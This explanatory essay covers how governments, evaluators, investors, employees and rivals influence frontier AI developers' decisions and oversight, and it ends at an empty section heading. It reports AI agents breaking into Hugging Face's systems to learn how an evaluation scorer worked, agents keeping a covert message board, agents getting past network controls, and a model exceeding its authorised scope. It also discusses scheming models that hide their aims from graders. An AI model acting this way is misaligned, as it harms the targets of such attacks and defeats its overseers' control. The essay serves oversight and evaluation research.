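# How outside actors influence frontier AI development and its oversight

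## How outsiders can reach decisions inside AI companies

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A frontier developer's managers decide how large a model to train, how to test it, who may use it and when, and they make many of these decisions before the public has heard of the model. Outsiders with a stake in these decisions include governments, independent testers, investors, chip makers and rival developers. Some can change what a developer does, but how much they can change depends on which decision they are trying to influence and how early they learn of it.

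### The decisions in order

A project begins with compute, the processing power that a developer needs to train and run its models. Executives and the board commit to it long before a given model exists. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, cites a press estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. An outsider can learn that such a deal exists and roughly what it costs, but usually not which models the chips will train. That detail tends to come late. On the day OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, it disclosed that training had taken more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

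The company also decides whether to start a training run, often without announcing it. OpenAI's managers made several such decisions in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and disclosed the restart four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Governments may know little more than other outsiders, because they too may rely on companies to volunteer information. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*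 (2026) said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model in its own work, often before any public release. Developers have few legal duties at this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with Californian and European AI rules, covers models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* goes further, requiring safeguards once a model under development crosses a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, points out that it is a breach of the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* that exposes the company to penalties under California law.

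Anthropic discloses a little more. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover internal models when Anthropic itself decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from management, has had the power to request external review of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

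Testing runs alongside all of this, and the developer decides what to test and whom to invite. Under its legal framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts but does not have to. The Hugging Face episode began during testing, and Not For Private Gain gives the sequence of events. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that OpenAI did not have to stop it. A server crashed on 4 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first messages, and had not learned of the attack itself until a week after it occurred, as Fortune (2026) reported. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a sustained period) might have noticed the messages in May, but a team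 at OpenAI did notice them that month and did not understand what they meant.

Outsiders hear most about decisions to release models, and at OpenAI these decisions have the clearest chain of command. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they secured terms that let the committee halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had held up other models. The public doesn't know which models were involved or why the committee intervened.

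The main public evidence about a model becomes available when the model is released. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the safety tests, on release day, 3 September. Six days later it expanded the stated limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That caveat came too late for readers to use it to argue for a later release.

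After a model is released, customers, researchers and attackers can all try it, and some of them will find things that the developer missed. The developer still decides whether to tighten the safeguards, restrict who may use the model or withdraw it, and it can do so quickly while the model runs on servers it controls. Once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it can no longer effectively withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

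### Three routes in

Outsiders reach these decisions by three routes, which work quite differently.

Access is what an outsider may see or use inside a developer: models, training records, code, monitoring systems, documents and staff. It gives outsiders information, but even if a tester with good access tells managers that a safeguard fails, the managers can still release the model.

Regulation can require a developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident or meet a condition before release, with a penalty for failing. This route also includes powers that governments already hold, such as the one behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and bargains like the one the two attorneys general struck. These duties can bind a company that disagrees with them, but officials usually also need some access to know whether it has complied.

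Investment, taken broadly to include suppliers and funders, changes what a company can afford. Shareholders and lenders pay for the chips, while chip makers and cloud providers decide whom to supply and when. This directly affects safety because safeguards use compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors, which will be harder to sustain for a developer short of chips or cash. Investment can just as easily work against safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have mostly bet on speed, and that commitments already made will keep the companies from slowing down.

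A forum post divides these routes more finely, in a preliminary list of fifteen levers on frontier companies. People can join a company, build tools for it or collaborate with it. They can regulate it, sue it or set standards for it. They can try to persuade its staff, spread ideas among them, or change what society expects of them. They can also invest in the company, sell to it, buy from it, compete with it, shape its supply of talent, or insure it. The author reports spending one day thinking about the list, does not analyse how effective the levers are, and expects important gaps in the part on governance. The list is therefore useful for checking for obvious omissions, but not for deciding what to try first. Most of the levers fit one of the three routes. Persuasion fits badly because it changes what people inside a company want, rather than what they know, owe or can afford.

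Unlike the inventory, the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes the actors who shape advanced AI and their levers from the pathways by which other people get those actors to use those levers. A tester who briefs a member of parliament, for example, is using a pathway to a lever that parliament holds.

### A test of influence

Knowing the route doesn't settle whether an outsider will get anywhere. Four questions cover most of what else matters:

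- Information: does the outsider know enough about the model and the pending decision to ask for a specific change?
- Leverage: can the outsider impose a cost on the developer, or withhold something it needs?
- Authority: does the outsider hold a recognised power to stop or change a training run, an internal deployment or a release?
- Time: can the outsider's action take effect before the decision becomes too costly to reverse, or impossible?

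An outsider who wants a particular change will nearly always need information and time, plus either leverage or authority. This framework was devised for the comparisons that follow. It is not established in the literature, and it gives judgements rather than scores. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a good case to try it on, if a board committee counts as an outsider. The committee has formal authority and has used some of it, but it is doubtful that it has enough information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the committee's part-time members, and nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI told them about the earlier containment failures.

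Rosenbacke and colleagues use a stricter standard because they are defining control. They say control exists only where identifiable people or bodies can actually notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit its consequences "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people or bodies must also answer for failing to do so when they should have. Warning, auditing and publishing do not count as control on their own.

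Information, authority and time appear in both schemes. The differences lie in leverage and accountability. An investor who can refuse the next round of funding has no control in the paper's sense, yet may well get a release postponed, and a test of influence has to register that. The paper's demand for accountability, on the other hand, matters most for judging whether an arrangement will still work in five years; it says less about whether a given outsider can change a decision next month. (Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The definition stands or falls without them, but the proposals deserve some extra scrutiny.)

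### One release, four outsiders

Suppose a developer has finished most of the training for a model and plans to release it in three months. An evaluator has a contract to test the model, a legislator sits on a technology committee, an investor owns 3% of the developer, and a chip maker supplies the developer's data centres. All four have heard that the model may be unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and they would like the release delayed.

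| Outsider | Information | Leverage | Authority | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator | Good on the model's behaviour, within the limits of the contract | A bad finding, if the contract allows publication | None | Enough, if testing starts now |
| Legislator | Public documents and whatever witnesses disclose | Hearings and the threat of a bill | None alone; a legislature could create it | Enough for a hearing, very likely too little for a new law |
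| Minority investor | Accounts, plus what management shares | Refusal to join the next funding round | None; other shareholders can outvote a 3% stake | Enough only if the company needs money before the release |
| Chip supplier | Order sizes and delivery dates, little about the model | Large over future models, small over this one | None over the release | Too little; the chips for this model are already running |

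None of the four outsiders can stop the release. The evaluator comes closest to changing it, because the developer's managers may be unwilling to ship a model with a documented flaw, but the decision is still theirs. The other three mostly need the evaluator's finding before they can ask for anything more specific than a delay. If the evaluator finds a way round the safeguards in the fourth week and is allowed to publish it, the legislator can question the company about it in the sixth, and the investor has a concrete reason to withhold money. If the contract forbids publication, the finding stays with the company and the other three have only rumours to act on.

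The results are also specific to this decision. If the decision were about a training run that the developer hopes to start in eighteen months, with chips it has not yet received, the supplier would go from having the least influence to perhaps having the most. The evaluator would have no model to test, and the legislator would have a realistic chance of passing legislation.

### Rivals as outsiders

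A company can also be an outside actor. OpenAI makes the decisions about Astra, but like the legislator and the investor, it has no authority over Anthropic's projects and sees only published information about them unless Anthropic chooses to share more. It does have leverage, because a competitor's release can take customers from Anthropic and displace it from the frontier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their safety policies to account for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework left open the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it could not make a model safe enough. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Rivals could influence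 both decisions without asking for anything or even knowing that the decisions were pending.

Rivals can also lead a company to be more cautious, at least on paper. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic has also committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and can adopt them at comparable cost. A rival with a better safeguard therefore has some influence over Anthropic, provided it reveals enough for Anthropic to judge the safeguard's effectiveness and cost.

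## The case for relying on the companies themselves

Some people who want more caution in AI development think outsiders should mainly try to influence the companies' decisions. Managers and researchers at a frontier developer know what the next model can do, have the skills to make it safer, and can change a training plan within days. Governments know less, are less skilled, and move more slowly. On this view, outsiders will achieve most by shaping company policies, winning over staff, and helping rival companies reach agreements.

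*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the most developed version of the argument. Karnofsky thought the risks were too poorly understood for good detailed rules, and that research alone might take decades to fix this. He therefore wanted companies to publish rough "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a particular safeguard if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Companies would revise these commitments as they found problems in practice, much as a software firm releases a crude first version of a product to learn from its users. He suggested that outside critics spend less time complaining about rigour and more time checking how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

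Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how one company's good practice might spread to the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". A company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its reputation for care attracts recruits. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he reports, those companies then take more interest in the practice. (He calls the practice only "X", which gives outsiders no way to check the claim.)

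Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. Anthropic's rivals follow it towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safeguards, and he believes even the best safeguards are too inadequate to justify the acceleration.

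Few people would rely on the companies alone, and Amodei would not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. Yet he has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that because laws take time, companies should set standards together while legislators work.

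### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He had concluded that the industry must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

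In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions) could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so. He does not mean halting training.

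The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
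3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Industry leaders welcomed Amodei's essay but made only narrow commitments. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* collects the main replies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay was headed in the right direction but needed work on the details, and he linked it to DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body.

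Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This falls well short of Amodei's proposal, because a company that withholds a model can still use it internally to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei most.

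The first step produced two firm pledges, but none of these replies included a limit on how fast a company would improve its models. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older GovAI paper, describes one form such a limit could take, in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. In the weakest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In stronger versions, developers agree in advance to pause, or share one auditor and all pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires them to pause. Everything the companies have done so far belongs to the weakest version.

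### The White House Accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company undertook to put four things in place:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems
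- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalty and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also sets no qualifications or independence test for auditors, requires no particular testing method and imposes no duty to publish the auditors' findings. A company could choose a friendly auditor, keep a damning report private and still claim to have complied. The board committee is supposed to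 see that problems get fixed, but the accord does not specify what the committee must do if management disagrees.

None of the four measures limits the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By the test of influence set out above, the accord could give auditors some information, but it gives no outsider leverage or authority. Its best feature is probably its breadth. Meta, for example, has now accepted the principle of outside assessment, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

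### What the companies have given up

A company can sign a page of principles without giving up much. Decisions that require it to give up time or money are better evidence of its commitment, and OpenAI and Anthropic made at least five such decisions between August and November 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | What it left out | What had happened outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Other kinds of training, apart from that run | Hugging Face had found the break-in; AI company employees had published an open letter |
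| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, August | Apparently its discovery that Claude models had broken into three organisations | Several weeks | Lower-risk environments | OpenAI had disclosed its own incident |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Agents evading network controls (accounts differ) | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Less capable models | Outside investigators had reported on the Hugging Face attack; Amodei had called for a slowdown |
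| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Safety concerns among its researchers | No fixed period | Use of the model inside OpenAI | As above |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, November | No specific incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Models already on sale | Pressure for regulation had grown, and Democrats had won back Congress |

Anthropic described its August pause in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and disclosed there that it had also halted outside cyber evaluations. Press reports give different triggers for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press tied it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's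 latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about the shelved model. According to Reuters, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's November decision is the most interesting of the five because the company was not responding to a recent accident. Amodei said publicly that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according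 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions support the claim about speed. Within weeks of a problem, and sometimes within days, the companies halted work that outsiders could barely see, which no legislature could have done. The decisions also meet one of Rosenbacke and colleagues' conditions for believing in a stop, which is that somebody has used it.

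The claim about information is weaker, because a company may hold nearly all the relevant data and still fail to understand it, or understand it and not disclose it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe how the agents built a new message board within days after OpenAI wiped the old one and restarted its evaluations. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

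It is also hard to tell which of these decisions the companies would have made anyway, since each came after bad publicity, pressure from staff or the prospect of regulation. In every case the company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to resume. In the same November essay, Amodei suggested that a law might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself is less than a quarter of that. The gap is understandable, since a longer wait would put Anthropic at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on, but it gives some idea of how much less cautious a company is when it has to act alone.

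Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause is evidence against relying on the companies. Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and for a time the pledge made the policy the best example of a company binding itself. Semafor reported that under the rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports instead of the pledge.

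Anthropic abandoned a duty to pause in February, then paused some training in the summer and delayed more training in November without any such duty. One explanation is that it is willing to stop for a few weeks when it chooses, but unwilling to promise a stop of unknown length while competitors catch up. Supporters of relying on the companies can fairly reply that the stops were real and the old pledge had been mostly theoretical. But outsiders who had relied on the pledge learned in February that they had no say in whether Anthropic kept it.

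### Employees as a route

Unlike most outsiders, staff know what is happening inside the company, and the company needs them. In late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

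The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development deliberately, and made no demand of their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

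The letter seems to have had some effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and less than two months later Amodei borrowed its title and linked to it in his essay. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks. But Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of AI research as his reasons, and either might have been enough without the letter.

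Other employees have acted alone. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic a few days before the essay appeared, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to find flaws in its own alignment work, stayed. He said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that his company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Coxon's resignation drew more attention to his warning but ended his access to what Anthropic was doing. Hubinger kept that access and can raise his concerns again when the company makes its next decision.

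Speaking to outsiders can be riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a spokesperson. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

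The two accounts may both be partly true. An employee who passes internal information to an evaluator could be helping with safety and breaking company policy at the same time. An outsider cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without seeing the messages. The effect on other staff is the same either way. An evaluator inside a company relies on employees to explain what the evaluator is seeing and point out what to look at, and employees will say less if they think speaking frankly could get them fired.

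Whistleblower law offers limited help here. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

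The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, don't qualify. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, mainly those made to public bodies or inside the company. A researcher who tells an outside evaluator that a legal training run is reckless therefore has little protection under either law.

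Anthropic's staff gained one more protection when the company went public on 19 November. Under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company may not punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The law could protect an employee who reported that executives had misled shareholders about safety, but it would not protect one who reported that a model was dangerous if the executives had been honest about the danger.

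### Promises that a company can revise

The main objection to relying on companies is that a company can change its own promises, and has the most reason to do so when keeping them becomes expensive. A pledge to pause requires nothing of a company until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, at which point pausing may mean losing billions of dollars and a place at the frontier. Anthropic's February rewrite is an example.

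Amodei himself made a related point in June 2025, when he argued for a federal law requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices, even though the leading companies were already publishing them. He wrote that the companies' incentive to be open might change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Eight months later, Anthropic made its own policy less demanding. Amodei still promises that the company would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. But Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would discover that it had been wrong.

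Karnofsky could answer that the policies were meant to be revised. Nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good safety policy, and a company that could never change its first attempt would either follow bad rules or publish none. This is a good defence of many revisions, such as adopting a better test for dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker when a company keeps measuring the danger but removes the promise to stop. That change needs its own justification, and in almost any year a company could say that its competitors haven't stopped.

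One argument for relying on the companies is that their public promises create expectations that others can enforce, even if the company never meant them to. A rival can match a promise, a recruit can choose an employer because of it, and a legislator can copy it into a bill. Rosenbacke and colleagues coded fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began by agreement among the banks and later became law.

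Events in the autumn of 2026 partly fit this pattern. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators almost immediately, and the accord later extended a weaker form of it to other companies. However, the pledge does not explain everything that followed. California's governor signed two bills on independent verification of AI companies in September, but the policy group Fathom had introduced the idea in June 2025, and Anthropic had backed the bills in August, before Amodei wrote his essay.

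The reply also depends on somebody being willing to penalize a company that breaks its word. What happened after Anthropic's rewrite is discouraging. Less than nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. It might have raised more had it kept the pledge, or it may have lost recruits whom nobody has counted, but investors as a group plainly did not treat the change as disqualifying.

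This suggests that outsiders who work through the companies should pay as much attention to who can change a promise as to what it contains. The least demanding step in the scheme that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is publication, which a developer can begin, and presumably abandon, without anyone else's agreement. Their next step is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a project. A developer could sign one voluntarily, without waiting for a legislature, but would then need someone else's consent to back out.

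## The case for independent evaluators with inside access

Many people who doubt the companies' promises think outsiders need information before they need new powers. A legislator who doesn't know how a model behaved during training can't write a sensible rule about training, and an investor who has only the company's word can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. These skeptics therefore want independent experts to work inside the companies, with enough access to check what the companies claim. Regulators, investors and the public could then act on what the experts find.

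Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for signs of deception, sets out the case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo thinks this is too late and too narrow. A model with bad aims could do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices rather than the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to an alarm. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

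OpenAI's experience supports the point about internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks. They ran into new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests around those failures. An outsider who had seen only the old test results would have had no reason to worry.

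### What each level of access can check

The argument took its current form in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with "black-box" access can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper, explains that "white-box" methods give greater confidence in a claim that a model is safe because they let auditors examine its internals. An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards, retrain the model to bring out abilities that are normally hidden, and study how it arrives at an answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the code, training data and internal test results so they could examine how the company built the model.

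Others have since tried to turn this argument into an auditing standard. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper had 47 co-authors and defined four "AI Assurance Levels". Under Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states why it believes a system is safe, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute each claim in that statement. Combining the assurance levels with this approach gives a rough guide to how much access an evaluator needs to check each kind of claim.

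| What the evaluator can reach | A claim it can check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished model, as customers use it | The model refuses a given set of dangerous requests | Whether it would refuse if it did not suspect a test |
| A version without safeguards, plus its raw reasoning | The model cannot do certain dangerous tasks | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
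| The weights | Retraining and strong attacks bring out no hidden ability | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Copies saved during training | No dangerous tendency appeared and then dropped out of sight | Whether training rewarded such a tendency |
| Training data, and records of the developer's changes | Training did not reward deception | What the model has done since, in real work |
| Logs and monitors from internal deployment | The model has not misbehaved at work, and the monitors would have noticed | Whether managers acted on any alarms |
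| Internal messages and staff | The company follows its own safety rules | Anything staff did not notice or write down |

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) roughly the access described in the first two rows for a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers to a risk questionnaire. METR could start measuring the model's capabilities, but it had to rely on OpenAI's answers for anything the company had done with the model internally.

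The middle rows are the least familiar, and Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why they might be necessary. Apollo's main worry is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses the right moments to act and people can't follow its reasoning. Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes that it will please its graders for now so that it can keep its own goals for later, but by the end it no longer writes such things. It may have lost the tendency or learned not to write it down, and a test of the finished model could give the same result either way.

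A saved copy from the middle of training would reveal the change. The training data could then help an evaluator find the cause. One faulty dataset might have taught the model to reason this way, which is fairly easy to fix, or the pressure might have come from hundreds of training tasks at once, which is harder to fix. The evaluator would also need to know how the developer responded. If staff responded to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, and did this often enough, the nicer reasoning would no longer be evidence of anything. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

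These records are among the most valuable secrets in the industry. Apollo distinguishes secrets useful only in bulk, such as training data, from those a person can memorize, such as a new algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by making evaluators work on its own machines and limiting what they copy, but it has little besides a confidentiality agreement to protect an algorithm. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the short stretch of training data between two saved copies of a model that behave differently.

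Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both sides. Some of these methods already work. MINT Lab describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark on which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers as writing that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These methods suit a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended search through a company's records.

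### The Hugging Face investigation

The aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what inside access can achieve. By the end of July 2026, the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible but knew very little about how they had worked together or why.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 26 August, six weeks after the attack, they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (METR, 2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators could not have learned this by testing a finished model.

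The investigators needed OpenAI's consent at every stage. Reuters reported that they had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what they had. Their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been exchanging messages since May.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They acknowledged, however, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A fully independent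 report might therefore have been more critical.

Even with the transcripts, three people could not read so much material in six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that the field lacks good ways to oversee groups of AI agents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.)

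### Who controls publication

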